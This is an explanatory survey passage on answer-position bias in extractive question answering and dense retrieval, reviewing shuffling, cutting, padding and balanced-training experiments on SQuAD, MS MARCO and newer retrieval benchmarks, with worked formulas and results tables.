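Cutting the text before an answer moves the answer earlier in the passage, but no cut can move an answer later. If only the last sentence of the lighthouse passage is kept, "Marta Hale" moves from word 16 to word 1. Cutting the text after an answer doesn't change its absolute position, but it removes the later words that the model would otherwise learn to avoid, as in Ko and colleagues' experiment with passages cut to their first sentence.

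The model also gets less practice at ignoring irrelevant text, and it never sees evidence that the cut removed. Ko and colleagues objected to both cutting and shuffling because word positions within a sentence may still reveal the answer even when sentence positions no longer do.

Padding can change an answer's position without altering the text. A short passage leaves many of BERT's 512 input slots empty, and the empty slots usually all go at the end, where training ignores them. Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023), in *A Frustratingly Easy Improvement for Position Embeddings via Random Padding*, measured the effect of this on Wikipedia passages from the TriviaQA dataset. Training updated the first slot's embedding at every step but the last slot's at only 62.58% of steps. F1 was 65.36 for answers in the first quarter of the slots and 57.03 for those in the last quarter. The two groups of answers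 may also differ in difficulty, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Their remedy is to move a random number of empty slots in front of the question. If the question, passage and special markers fill $m$ of $n$ slots, the number moved, $k$, lies between 0 and $n - m$. Counting one slot per word and ignoring punctuation, the lighthouse question and passage fill 31 slots with their three markers, so $k$ can be at most 481. "Marta" can then appear anywhere from slot 21 to slot 502. The question and passage shift together, so the distances between their words stay the same. At test time the input has its normal form.

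Tao and colleagues trained BERT on passages of about 100 words and tested it on passages of 100 to 800. Random padding raised F1 from 39.67 to 43.43 on questions whose answers all lay beyond the first 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and lowered it from 71.92 to 71.14 on the rest. About a third of the improved answers had been nearly right and only gained a more exact boundary. On NewsQA the method made almost no difference (70.93 with it, 70.96 without) because long articles fill most inputs, leaving little padding to move.

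Padding equalises the use of slots but not the position of answers within the passage. An answer in the first sentence stays there after the shift. A model could still learn to look just after the marker that separates question and passage, so padding alone is a weak defence against a skewed training set like Ko and colleagues'.

Ko and colleagues tried a related method that also makes the spacing between position numbers uneven. They drew 384 of the 512 position numbers at random, sorted them and assigned them to the words in order, so two neighbouring words might get the numbers 40 and 43. For BERT trained on examples with answers in the first sentence, this raised overall F1 from 37.48 to 50.49 but lowered F1 on questions answered in the first sentence from 85.81 to 80.73. The irregular gaps presumably make it harder for the model to use the real distances between words.

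### Writing new questions for neglected positions

Writing new questions is the only remedy that adds information about the neglected parts of a passage without altering the text. If every passage has one question answered at its beginning, one in its middle and one at its end, the model cannot tell from the passage alone where the answer is and has to use the question.

Equalising answer positions used to take human labour. The way annotators work affects where answers fall. Hofstätter and colleagues cite an earlier study in which annotators who saw one question and one passage at a time chose answers evenly across the text. MS MARCO's annotators had a list of ten passages for each question, which may have favoured passages with an early answer. Collecting MS MARCO again was impractical because it has hundreds of thousands of queries, so Hofstätter and colleagues rotated the passages instead.

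Language models make new questions easy to produce, but these questions differ from human ones. *Can LLMs Design Good Questions Based on Context?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that model-written questions cover a passage more evenly but tend to need longer, more descriptive answers. Adding them only for late positions would therefore tend to make late answers longer, and the model might learn that pattern instead. Generating questions in the same way for all positions reduces this risk. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* did this for document search, using the same imagined reader, difficulty and question length for all three parts of a document. The paper acknowledges that question style may still vary with position.

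Quality control can also bring the skew back. After automatic checks that each question could be answered only from its intended part of the document, 70% of the remaining questions were about the beginning, 13% about the middle and 17% about the end, so the researchers still had to discard examples to balance the positions.

### What "balanced" means

Every calculation above depends on how position is measured. Sentence positions are easy to interpret, but they depend on the program that finds the boundaries, and some web text has no punctuation. They also hide differences within a sentence, so a set with equal sentence counts can still have most of its first-sentence answers in the opening few words. Words and characters give finer measurements. Word counts vary with how each model splits text, while character counts are the same for every model but correspond less directly to positions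 in a network's input. Finer groups also contain fewer examples each, so balancing them means discarding more examples or giving larger weights to the rarest positions.

Another choice is whether to measure position absolutely or as a fraction of passage length. A third of SQuAD's answers are in the first sentence, but Hofstätter and colleagues judged SQuAD 2.0 relatively unbiased when they measured answer starts as fractions of the passage. Both descriptions are right, since the first sentence may be half of a short passage. Absolute position seems more relevant to the shortcut for a model with absolute position embeddings, such as BERT. The fraction is more useful for checking whether annotators or writers favoured one part of the text.

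Short passages complicate absolute balancing because they have no late positions. Suppose a set of 1,000 examples has 400 two-sentence passages and 600 four-sentence ones, and is balanced so that 500 answers are in sentences one and two and 500 are in sentences three and four. All 400 short passages have early answers, so the long passages must supply 100 early answers and 500 late ones. A model that can tell long passages from short ones could then learn to favour the second half of long passages, which contains the answer in 500 of the 600, even though the overall counts are equal. The balanced SQuAD set of 51,895 examples probably has a milder version of this flaw, which cannot be measured from the sentence counts alone.

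Balancing separately within bands of similar length avoids the problem but can discard much of the data. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* sorted examples into fifteen cells, using five length bands and three equal parts of each document. The smallest cell held 8,189 of the 481,236 available examples, so the largest set with equal cells would have 122,835, about a quarter of the total. This method also doesn't equalise absolute positions. The middle third starts around character 85 in a document of 256 characters and around character 2,731 in one of 8,192, and training data balanced across thirds still has far more evidence near character 100 than near character 5,000.

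## What balancing does for models that extract answers

The most direct tests of balancing on extractive models start from the training set whose answers are all in the first sentence, where BERT's F1 falls furthest, to 37.48. Ko and colleagues tried to correct that set by either shuffling the sentences of each passage or cutting each passage to its first sentence. The table gives F1 on all development questions.

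| Training examples | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-sentence answers, passages unedited | 27.92 | 37.48 | 45.27 |
| The same, cut to the first sentence | 63.21 | 81.18 | 82.84 |
| The same, sentences shuffled | 65.20 | 81.90 | 86.18 |
| Random SQuAD sample of equal size | 70.52 | 85.06 | 88.32 |

Measured against the random sample, shuffling recovered 93% of the lost F1 for BERT, 95% for XLNet and 88% for BiDAF. Cutting recovered 92%, 87% and 83%, respectively.

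Only shuffling gives the models practice on answers in later sentences, but cutting works nearly as well. The practice may still help XLNet, which gained 3.34 points more from shuffling than from cutting. BERT's difference of 0.72 points is small enough to be chance, since the published table gives one score per setting and no measure of variation between runs.

After shuffling, models still score 2 to 5 points below those trained on the random sample. Shuffling may hurt scores by damaging the text, and it also leaves the sentence counts uneven, which may contribute to the gap. The questions may also contribute, because they all ask about the opening sentences of Wikipedia paragraphs, while the random sample covers a wider range of facts. Editing the passages could not change what the questions ask about. The experiment does not separate these causes.

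### Why a good score did not settle the matter

Despite these scores, Ko and colleagues maintained their objections that finer positional cues remain and that models cannot learn to reason across sentences from damaged passages.

The lighthouse passage shows what a finer cue might look like. Suppose the question is "Who built the lighthouse?" and the answer is "Elias Roe". Across the six possible orders of the three sentences, the answer starts at word 2, 6, 11 or 15 of the passage, but "Elias" is always the second word of its sentence. If most training answers came that early in their sentences, a model could learn to look just after each full stop, and shuffling the sentences would not discourage this. The development set would probably not expose such a rule, since its Wikipedia sentences and SQuAD questions are like those in the training set. The score of 81.90 is therefore weak evidence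 against the worry that models learn finer cues, and the stronger effect that Lyu and colleagues found for character and word positions gives that worry some support.

The worry about reasoning is hard to test on SQuAD because most of its questions need only one sentence. A model that had failed to learn to connect sentences would score almost as well as one that had learned to. Other researchers have accepted shuffling for single-sentence questions. Lai and colleagues shuffled sentences when they built one of their synthetic datasets from SQuAD, to stop models from learning that two particular sentences were always adjacent.

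### Larger and later models

Tran and Kretchmar (2023), in *Single-Sentence Reader*, repeated the first-sentence training with six models: the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa (a BERT pretrained for longer on more text) and SpanBERT (a variant with a pretraining task about span boundaries). For comparison, they also trained the models on an ordinary SQuAD sample of the same size (27,929 examples). The table gives F1 separately for development questions answered in the first sentence and for the rest.

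| Model | First-sentence training: first / later | Ordinary sample: first / later |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 87.3 / 17.5 | 86.3 / 84.8 |
| BERT large | 90.9 / 17.5 | 89.4 / 89.0 |
| RoBERTa base | 91.6 / 34.3 | 90.7 / 90.3 |
| RoBERTa large | 93.8 / 22.2 | 93.5 / 93.2 |
| SpanBERT base | 90.3 / 26.0 | 89.2 / 89.0 |
| SpanBERT large | 92.6 / 20.2 | 92.5 / 92.5 |

Larger models were no less prone to the shortcut. The base and large versions of BERT scored the same on later answers, and the large versions of RoBERTa and SpanBERT did worse than the base ones. When trained on an ordinary spread of answer positions, all six models did well on both groups.

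The table also shows that spreading answers out lowers scores on first-sentence answers very little. Models trained only on first-sentence answers scored on average 0.8 points higher on those answers than models trained on spread-out answers, but 66.9 points lower on the others.

A limited search found no study that repeats the shuffling and cutting experiments with newer models. Tran and Kretchmar come closest. They also trained models on passages cut to the first sentence, but at test time they had the models read each passage one sentence at a time as well. A separate language model first rewrote every sentence so it could stand alone, for example by replacing a pronoun with a name. The question-answering model then proposed an answer from each sentence, and they selected the one with the highest probability.

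In this form the method did poorly, with an average F1 of 65.2 on first-sentence answers and 50.8 on later ones. Tran and Kretchmar attribute this to comparing sentences, because the models had never learned to give low probabilities to a sentence without an answer. Softmax makes this worse, since the probabilities add up to one within each sentence. Suppose that for "Who repaired the lamp?" a model gives "Marta" a start score of 5, "lamp" 4, "Storms" 3 and every other word 0. Over the whole passage, "Marta" has the highest probability. When softmax is applied to each sentence separately, "Marta" gets 148.4 / (148.4 + 54.6 + 7), or 0.71, in the last sentence. "Storms" gets 20.1 / (20.1 + 3), or 0.87, because its sentence has only three other words and they all score 0, so the answer becomes "Storms".

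To fix this, the researchers added questions paired with sentences that could not answer them. For each question, a program searched the first sentences of other passages for ones that shared distinctive words with the question. The researchers added half as many of these mismatched pairs as there were real examples. F1 rose to 81.2 and 73.4, and then to 85.4 and 76.8 when the models had to answer every question.

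In this last and best form, BERT base averages about 75 F1 across the two groups, weighted by their size. Ko and colleagues obtained a higher score, 81.18, by cutting the training passages in the same way and then testing on whole passages. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different training settings, but reading sentence by sentence seems to require more processing without improving accuracy.

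Some of the errors are relevant to the worry about reasoning. One question asks which team won Super Bowl 50. The passage names the game in one sentence and the winner in the next, and the second sentence, even after rewriting, did not identify the game the Denver Broncos had won. In another passage, the rewriting model resolved "they" to the wrong team. So even SQuAD has questions that need more than one sentence, and a method that breaks the links between sentences gets some of them wrong.

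### Ordinary SQuAD has little to repair

These repairs start from a more extreme training set than anyone would choose to use. BERT trained on all of SQuAD scored almost the same on first-sentence answers (88.68 F1, 81.55 exact match) as on later ones (88.61 F1, 81.21 exact match).

Tran and Kretchmar's ordinary samples give similar results, with averages of 90.3 and 89.8 F1. The largest difference was 1.5 points, for BERT base, the weakest of the six models. The same kind of model showed no gap after training on three times as much data, so natural skew may matter a little more when examples are scarce. But the two studies also divided the passages into sentences slightly differently, which could contribute to the difference. Tran and Kretchmar count 3,435 first-sentence answers in the development set, and Ko and colleagues count 3,637.

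Lyu and colleagues concluded from their experiments with front and back halves that dataset builders should make sure answer positions are balanced. Those experiments show what happens when one half is missing entirely, but they did not compare a model trained on a balanced set with one trained on the natural set. On SQuAD's sentence groups, such a comparison would show little gain from balancing.

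### How many later answers are enough

Results from the extreme set and the natural one leave open how much of each kind of example a model needs. Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT base on 5,000 SQuAD examples at a time and varied the share of anti-shortcut examples from 0 to 1. For the positional shortcut, a share of 0 means all 5,000 answers are in the first sentence, and a share of 1 means none are. They repeated the training with five random seeds.

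Scores on first-sentence and later answers were equal when the share of later answers was 0.7, or 3,500 later answers to 1,500 first-sentence ones. Higher shares lowered the scores on first-sentence answers. Presumably the model learns the same shortcut in reverse, because training lowers the scores it gives to words at the front as first-sentence answers become rare.

A reader might have expected the scores to meet at 0.5. But "later" covers many places and "first sentence" only one. If answers fell equally often in each of the $m$ sentences of a passage, the share outside the first sentence would be

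$$a = \frac{m-1}{m}$$

which is 0.67 for three sentences, 0.75 for four and 0.80 for five. With equal halves, the first sentence would still be by far the likeliest single place to find an answer in any passage of more than two sentences. This may explain why the scores meet well above one half, though SQuAD's passages vary in length and the formula ignores how hard the questions are.

In natural SQuAD, about 68% of training answers already fall outside the first sentence, which is close to the mixture at which the scores met. The mixture experiment and the parity of the fully trained BERT therefore support each other, despite the large difference in training-set size. They also show that making the two groups equal in size is not the same as making the model perform equally well on both. Equal sizes would require raising the share of first-sentence answers from 32% to 50%, which would move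 SQuAD away from that mixture.

This problem matters in practice because equalising two groups is a common method. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) used it in *Think Twice* as a baseline for judging more elaborate methods, for answer position and six other biases. For answer position, their program splits the training examples into two groups by the number of the sentence containing the answer, then repeats examples from the smaller group until the groups are equal in size. They searched for the threshold between the groups that gave the largest gap in performance.

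The effect of such a rule on SQuAD depends on where the threshold falls. If it separates the first sentence from the rest, the first-sentence examples are the rarer group, and the program repeats each of them about 2.1 times on average. If it falls after the second sentence, there are 48,856 early answers and 38,556 late ones, so the program repeats the late ones instead, about 1.3 times each on average. The following shares are calculated from the sentence counts of Ko and colleagues and assume that the proportions within each group stay the same.

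| Way of balancing SQuAD | Answers outside the first sentence |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Two equal groups, divided after the first sentence | 50% |
| Two equal groups, divided after the second sentence | 71% |
| Five equal groups | 80% |

Dividing after the second sentence happens to fall almost exactly at the crossing point, while using five equal groups goes past it. The harm to first-sentence answers may still be slight, since five equal groups in a set of 51,895 examples leave 10,379 first-sentence answers, and 1,500 were enough at the crossing point, but nobody appears to have measured it. Anyone balancing a dataset this way would do well to check the score on the formerly favoured group, which is the one balancing could harm.

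### When equal scores are the wrong target

Equal scores can mislead as well. Mikula and colleagues measure a model's reliance on a shortcut by the gap between its exact-match scores on two groups of questions. To allow for chance, they draw 100 random samples of 800 questions from each group and note a low value and a high value, which cut off the extreme 2.5% at either end. If $E_1^{\text{low}}$ and $E_1^{\text{high}}$ are these values for one group, and $E_2^{\text{low}}$ and $E_2^{\text{high}}$ for the other, the measure is

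$$\text{prediction bias} = \max\left(0,\; E_1^{\text{low}} - E_2^{\text{high}},\; E_2^{\text{low}} - E_1^{\text{high}}\right)$$

If one group ranges from 80 to 85 and the other from 70 to 76, the bias is 4, the gap between 76 and 80. If the ranges overlap, the bias is 0.

Mikula and colleagues point out two weaknesses of any such gap. First, a method can shrink it merely by making the model worse on the better group, so they also report the score on the weaker group. Second, some questions are harder for everyone. SQuAD's development questions have answers from several annotators, so the researchers scored the annotators against one another on the same two groups to estimate how much of a gap comes from the questions themselves. There is no point in trying to reduce a model's gap below that level.

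For the other shortcuts that Shinoda and colleagues tested, word matching and type matching, a gap between shortcut and anti-shortcut examples remained at almost every mixture, even those made up mostly of anti-shortcut examples. One possible explanation is that models learn these shortcuts too readily for balancing to remove them. Another is that, whatever the model has learned, a question is easier when the passage repeats its words beside the answer or contains only one date to answer a "when". Both may be true. Sentence position seems unusually well suited to balancing in SQuAD because it has so little to do with how difficult a question is.

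Lai and colleagues ran a more controlled mixture experiment, also on shortcuts other than position. They made two versions of each example, one that a shortcut could solve and one that required the model to recognise a paraphrase. For the question "When did Luther graduate?", the harder version of the passage has two dates, 1501 for entering the university and 1506 for the degree. The easier version leaves out the sentence with 1501, so any model that looks for a date will succeed. Because every example exists in both versions, they could vary the share of shortcut examples from 0 to 90% without changing the topics or the number of examples.

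BiDAF and BERT both scored lower on the harder questions when trained on a larger share of shortcut examples, over five runs each. On the dataset with the Luther question, BiDAF fell from 69 F1 with no shortcut examples to 55 when they made up 90% of the training set, while its scores on the easier questions stayed fairly steady. The gap between the two kinds of question remained when shortcut examples made up half the training set, and even at 10%, BiDAF scored about 24 points higher on the easier questions late in training. Because the model had so few shortcut examples to learn from, much of that difference probably comes from the questions being easier, and no change in the mixture would remove that part.

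## What balancing does for document retrieval

The extractive models in the experiments above always received the right passage, but most question-answering systems first have to find it. A retriever searches a collection for the few documents that best match the question, and a second model answers from those alone. If the retriever represents the lighthouse passage mainly by its first sentence, the passage will rank high for "Who built the lighthouse?", but for "Who repaired the lamp?" it may rank below dozens of other passages about lamps. The second model then can't give the correct answer, because it doesn't receive the passage that names Marta Hale.

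### Contrastive training, nDCG@10 and PSI

A dense retriever turns every document into a vector, a list of a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, before any question arrives. At search time, it turns the question into a vector too and ranks the documents by how similar their vectors are to the question's.

Such models usually learn by contrastive training, which pulls a question's vector towards the document that answers it and away from the other documents in the same batch. If $s(q,d)$ is the cosine similarity of question $q$ and document $d$, $d^+$ is the right document, $B$ is the batch and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply differences count, the loss is

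$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{d \in B} e^{s(q,d)/\tau}}$$

This is softmax again, applied to documents instead of words. Suppose the batch size is 256 and $\tau$ is 0.05. If the correct document has a similarity of 0.6 and the other 255 each have 0.3, the correct document gets a probability of 0.61 and the loss is 0.49.

Position does not appear in the formula. But the vector is the same length whether the document has 50 words or 1,000, so it can't record everything. If every training question is about the opening of its document, later details never help the model pick out the right document, and training pushes it towards vectors that describe the opening.

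The usual score for a ranking is nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. For a question with one relevant document at rank $r$, it is

$$\text{nDCG@10} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\log_2(r+1)} & \text{if } r \leq 10 \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A relevant document counts for 1 in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.29 in tenth and nothing in eleventh. When there are several relevant documents, the score is the sum of their values divided by the highest possible sum.

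To measure how much a retriever depends on position, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval*, introduced the Position Sensitivity Index (PSI). It sorts the questions into groups by where the evidence is in the document and compares the worst average score with the best:

$$\text{PSI} = 1 - \frac{\min_g s_g}{\max_g s_g}$$

where $s_g$ is the average score in position group $g$. A retriever with 0.60 in its best group and 0.45 in its worst has a PSI of 0.25. One that scores 0.02 everywhere has a perfect PSI of 0, so the index means little without the average score beside it. Because it uses only the two extremes, it also tends to rise when the same questions are in more and smaller groups. PSI values from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare.

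### Rerankers trained on MS MARCO

The first evidence that balancing helps search came from rerankers, models that reorder the results of a simpler search. Hofstätter and colleagues used keyword search to find up to 1,000 candidate passages from MS MARCO and trained models to reorder them. One model read the question and passage together, and another encoded them as separate vectors, as a dense retriever does. They trained each model once on the original passages, where answers tend to come early, and once on rotated ones, then tested both trained versions on both kinds of passages. The figures are nDCG@10.

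| Model | Training passages | Original test | Rotated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reading | Original | 0.432 | 0.395 |
| Joint reading | Rotated | 0.416 | 0.415 |
| Separate vectors | Original | 0.373 | 0.329 |
| Separate vectors | Rotated | 0.362 | 0.364 |

Rotation made the models perform almost equally well on the two tests. It raised their scores by 0.020 and 0.035 on the rotated test and lowered them by 0.016 and 0.011 on the original one. On the original test alone, balancing would have appeared to make search slightly worse.

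The rotated test also contains damaged text, which could have lowered scores by itself. SQuAD offers a check because its answer positions, measured as a fraction of the passage, are spread fairly evenly. On SQuAD, the joint-reading model trained on original passages scored 0.908 on the original test and 0.902 on the rotated one, so damaged text probably explains little of the drop on MS MARCO.

A third model, TK, keeps a separate vector for each word, so the researchers could measure how much a word's position affected its vector. After training on the original passages, the vectors for two occurrences of a word were on average 0.176 less similar when the positions differed than when they were the same. Training on rotated passages reduced this difference to 0.021.

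Balanced training on MS MARCO also slightly improved the results of some models that were later trained on SQuAD. The separate-vector model scored 0.792 with balanced MS MARCO training and 0.788 with ordinary MS MARCO training, a statistically significant difference. The joint-reading model did not benefit.

### Retrievers in current use

A retriever that overlooks late evidence does more damage than a reranker that does, because a reranker can only reorder the documents the retriever found. In *PosIR*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten widely used dense retrievers on generated questions in ten languages, with exactly one relevant document per question. They grouped the questions by document length before comparing positions, because a model that seems to fail on late evidence may actually be failing on long documents.

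The average PSI rose from 0.18 for documents of up to 512 tokens to 0.41 for those between 1,536 and 2,048. Most models did best on early evidence, but NV-Embed-v2 did best on evidence near the end, with a PSI of 0.81 on the longest documents.

This was hard to predict from standard benchmark scores. KaLM-Embedding-12B scored highest of the ten models on the retrieval part of MMTEB, a broad multilingual benchmark, but second-lowest on PosIR's longest documents. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks fell from 0.73 for the shortest documents to 0.39 for the longest, though ten models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely.

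Zeng and colleagues found no clear link between PSI and a model's size, vector length or other design features, and suggested that differences in training data may matter more. Size may still matter within a model family, since PSI on the longest documents falls from 0.49 to 0.44 to 0.34 across the three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding. Separating the effects of design and data required training different models on the same data and changing only the position of the evidence.

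### Eight models and four training mixtures

*Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) reports that experiment. The researchers divided English Wikipedia articles into three equal parts (beginning, middle and end) and had GPT-4o-mini, a language model, write search queries that only one part could answer. Three rerankers then scored each query against all three parts, and the researchers kept a query only if every reranker scored the intended part at least 0.3 above both others. They used rerankers because these models are less sensitive to position than dense retrievers, and a position-sensitive check might have reintroduced the bias under study.

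Only 16% of the 2.9 million queries were kept. As a further check, another language model judged whether each part, on its own, contained the answer. It found that 90.4% of the kept queries had an answer in the intended part and nowhere else, compared with 51.4% of those for which the rerankers had not all ranked the intended part first.

The researchers drew four training sets from the remaining queries. Three had 40,945 examples each, with the evidence always in the beginning of the document in one set, the middle in another and the end in the third. The fourth had 40,935 examples, divided equally among the three parts. All four sets had the same mix of document lengths, and every batch contained documents of similar length, so a model could not use length to identify the correct document.

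They trained eight models on each set, for 32 runs in total. BERT, Longformer and two sizes of ModernBERT are encoders, which process each word using the words on both sides of it. GPT-2, BLOOM, TinyLlama-NoPE and Qwen3-0.6B are decoders, which use only the words before it. The largest model has 1.1 billion parameters.

The main test was SQuAD-PosQ, which sorts SQuAD's human-written questions into six groups by the character position where the answer starts. The table shows nDCG@10 for Qwen3-0.6B, averaged over three runs with newly sampled training data.

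| Training evidence | 0–100 | 100–200 | 200–300 | 300–400 | 400–500 | 500+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 0.688 | 0.645 | 0.574 | 0.514 | 0.475 | 0.399 |
| Middle | 0.549 | 0.649 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.636 | 0.514 |
| End | 0.402 | 0.442 | 0.497 | 0.574 | 0.663 | 0.704 |
| Balanced | 0.615 | 0.642 | 0.659 | 0.667 | 0.672 | 0.630 |

Each skewed model does best when the evidence is near where it was in training, while the balanced model's score stays between 0.615 and 0.672. All eight models showed this pattern, even those whose design might seem likely to counteract it.

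On the earliest answers, the balanced model scores 0.073 below the one trained on document beginnings. In answer extraction, the corresponding drop was less than one F1 point out of 100. An extractive model can process every word of a document with the question available, whereas a retriever must encode the document before the question is available. The balanced set also contains only 13,645 examples about beginnings, a third as many as the set devoted to them, which may account for part of the loss.

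### What the 56–87% reduction means

The study's headline result is that balanced training reduces PSI by 56–87% compared with the worst of each model's three skewed versions. The next table adds the best skewed version, again for SQuAD-PosQ but from the original single runs. The two nDCG@10 columns give the highest average among the skewed versions and the average of the balanced one.

| Model | Worst skewed PSI | Best skewed PSI | Balanced PSI | Best skewed nDCG@10 | Balanced nDCG@10 |
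|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.533 | 0.281 | 0.136 | 0.438 | 0.487 |
| Longformer-base | 0.331 | 0.236 | 0.143 | 0.539 | 0.543 |
| ModernBERT-base | 0.433 | 0.286 | 0.088 | 0.520 | 0.516 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.348 | 0.166 | 0.082 | 0.564 | 0.557 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.592 | 0.233 | 0.080 | 0.287 | 0.283 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.536 | 0.290 | 0.080 | 0.447 | 0.465 |
| TinyLlama-NoPE | 0.561 | 0.271 | 0.132 | 0.455 | 0.462 |
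| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.409 | 0.283 | 0.068 | 0.626 | 0.655 |

For ModernBERT-large, PSI falls from 0.348 to 0.082 by the headline measure, but only from 0.166 to 0.082 compared with the version trained on answers in the middle. Measured this way, the reductions in the table range from 39% to 76%. On four subject areas of PosIR, Qwen3-0.6B's PSI fell only from 0.341 to 0.261, or 23%.

For seven of the eight models, the skewed version least sensitive to position is the one trained on answers from the middle of documents. This makes sense because evidence is never more than half a document away from the middle. For three models, the middle-trained version also has a higher average nDCG@10 than the balanced one, by 0.004 to 0.007. Only three of the models could process the two benchmarks with longer documents, and for each of them the balanced version had the highest average on both benchmarks.

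None of these comparisons shows how much balancing would improve a retriever trained on ordinary data. The skewed sets put all their evidence in one third of the document, and real training sets are rarely so extreme. The queries that survived the checks drew heavily on the beginnings of documents, so training on that natural mixture would have given a more realistic comparison, but the researchers did not do this. The MS MARCO experiment of Hofstätter and colleagues is still better evidence of how much balancing improves on ordinary data, and it found modest gains.

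### Is it really position?

The end of a Wikipedia article may be more detailed than its beginning or cover a different kind of fact, so a model trained on endings could have learned to favour that kind of text rather than its position. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* tests this by placing the part of the document that answers each held-out question first, second and third in turn, with the same two other parts in the remaining places. In the lighthouse passage, the sentence about Marta Hale would take each of the three places, with the sentences about Roe and the storms in the other two.

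Evidence that came from the beginning, middle or end could thus appear in any of three places, which gives nine average scores. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation among these scores depended on the evidence's current place and how much on its original one. The current place explained 66.8–97.9% of the variation for the skewed versions of ModernBERT-base and Qwen3-0.6B, but at most 2.1% for the balanced versions.

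Shares of variation can mislead when the total variation is small, but the absolute differences show the same pattern. Moving the evidence changed the average nDCG@10 of the skewed models by 17 to 38 points out of 100, and that of the balanced models by less than one point. The two groups were less clearly separated on documents from the benchmarks themselves, where position explained 50.2–93.1% of the variation for skewed models and 1.3–12.2% for balanced ones. A passage's topic still has some influence, particularly in the Qwen3 version trained on beginnings, where the origin of the evidence explained 28.2% of the variation.

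In a second control, the researchers removed BERT's position information by setting its position embeddings to zero throughout training. With normal embeddings, nDCG@10 fell by about 0.030 from each of the six position groups to the next for the model trained on beginnings, and rose by 0.048 for the model trained on endings. With the embeddings set to zero, these changes shrank to +0.001 and −0.0001. Average nDCG@10 remained between 0.39 and 0.47, so the models could still retrieve relevant documents.

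BERT therefore needs its position embeddings to learn the shortcut from short passages. Removing position encoding would not necessarily stop other models from learning it. TinyLlama-NoPE has no explicit position encoding but learned the shortcut anyway, presumably because it processes each word using only the text up to that point, and the amount of preceding text indicates the word's position.

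Qwen3 was already sensitive to position before any retrieval training, and the training data changed which parts of a document mattered most. Before training, removing the last third of a document changed the model's document vector by 0.102, while removing either of the other thirds changed it by 0.014 or less, probably because the vector comes from the last token. After training on questions answered at the beginning of documents, removing the first third had the largest effect, a change of 0.257. After balanced training, removing the first, middle and last thirds changed the vector by 0.080, 0.059 and 0.088 respectively.

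### From missed documents to wrong answers

To see whether this affects answers, the researchers used each of the four versions of Qwen3-0.6B to retrieve passages for a larger language model, Qwen3-8B, which wrote the answers. They kept everything else fixed and asked about 12,000 SQuAD questions, 2,000 from each of the six position groups. Each retriever searched 20,233 passages and gave Qwen3-8B either the top one or the top five.

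When the retriever passed on one passage, the system's F1 was 52.3 on the earliest answers and 28.9 on the latest if the retriever had been trained on beginnings, and 47.5 and 45.4 if its training had been balanced. Averaged over the position groups, F1 was 48.6 with balanced training, 46.0 with training on middles, and a little over 41 with training on beginnings or endings. Passing on five passages raised every score and narrowed the differences, but with the retriever trained on beginnings, F1 was still over 20 points lower on the latest answers than on the earliest.

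In each group, F1 rose almost linearly with the share of questions for which the retriever found the right passage. When the retriever missed that passage, F1 fell to between 12.0 and 14.4. On the same questions, Qwen3-8B scored 16.9 to 19.3 with no passage, using what it had learned in training. A wrong passage was therefore worse than none, apparently because the model tended to decline to answer when the passage did not contain the answer.

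### What balanced training leaves behind

Some preference for the front seems to survive balancing. In one test, the researchers cut each PosIR document into five equal parts and reversed their order. The balanced models scored between 0.039 and 0.090 higher on questions whose evidence had moved to the front than on questions whose evidence had moved to the back. The gaps for models trained on beginnings were much larger, from 0.194 to 0.236.

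The front and back sets contain different questions, however, and one set may be easier. Before the reversal, the balanced Qwen3 already scored higher on questions with evidence at the back (0.469) than on those with evidence at the front (0.409). Comparing each set's scores before and after the reversal, then averaging the two differences, gives a front advantage of about 0.02 for ModernBERT-base, 0.04 for ModernBERT-large and −0.01 for Qwen3. The remaining front preference may therefore be smaller than the published gaps, and for Qwen3 it may not exist.

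The balanced model still scores lower on late answers in Korean. The researchers tested the Qwen3 models trained only on English on 66,639 Korean questions written by people. The balanced model scored between 0.602 and 0.634 for answers in the first 400 characters, 0.584 for those in the next 100, and 0.528 for those beyond character 500. The end-trained model scored 0.604 in that last group, which shows that better retrieval of late answers was possible. Still, the balanced model's PSI of 0.167 was far below the skewed models' 0.438 to 0.530. Because the Korean questions differ so much from the training queries, it is also unlikely that the models had merely learned some quirk of GPT-4o-mini's English.

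A few models kept position preferences of their own. The researchers moved the evidence in MS MARCO documents to ten different positions and measured the similarity between the question's vector and the document's. GPT-2's similarity was highest when the evidence came last after all three kinds of skewed training, even training on beginnings. TinyLlama's was highest when the evidence came first after training on middles. Balanced training made similarity vary least across positions for every model except BLOOM, but it still varied several times more for BERT and TinyLlama than for ModernBERT. These differences in similarity are small, and the way all eight models ranked documents still followed their training data.

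### Why skewed tests favour the shortcut

Balanced training can lower scores on ordinary benchmarks. The researchers also tested the models on three datasets from BEIR, a standard collection of search tests. SciFact tests retrieval of evidence about scientific claims, FEVER does the same for general claims, and HotpotQA contains questions that require information from several paragraphs. The table gives nDCG@10 averaged over all eight models.

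| Test | Trained on beginnings | Trained on middles | Trained on endings | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.351 | 0.368 | 0.340 | 0.393 |
| HotpotQA | 0.338 | 0.192 | 0.165 | 0.284 |
| FEVER | 0.491 | 0.164 | 0.156 | 0.357 |
| Average | 0.393 | 0.241 | 0.220 | 0.345 |

Models trained on evidence near the start of documents do better than balanced models on HotpotQA and FEVER, where most of the evidence is near the start, but balanced models do better on SciFact, where it is more spread out. As in answer extraction, failures on late evidence barely lower a model's score when the test contains little of it.

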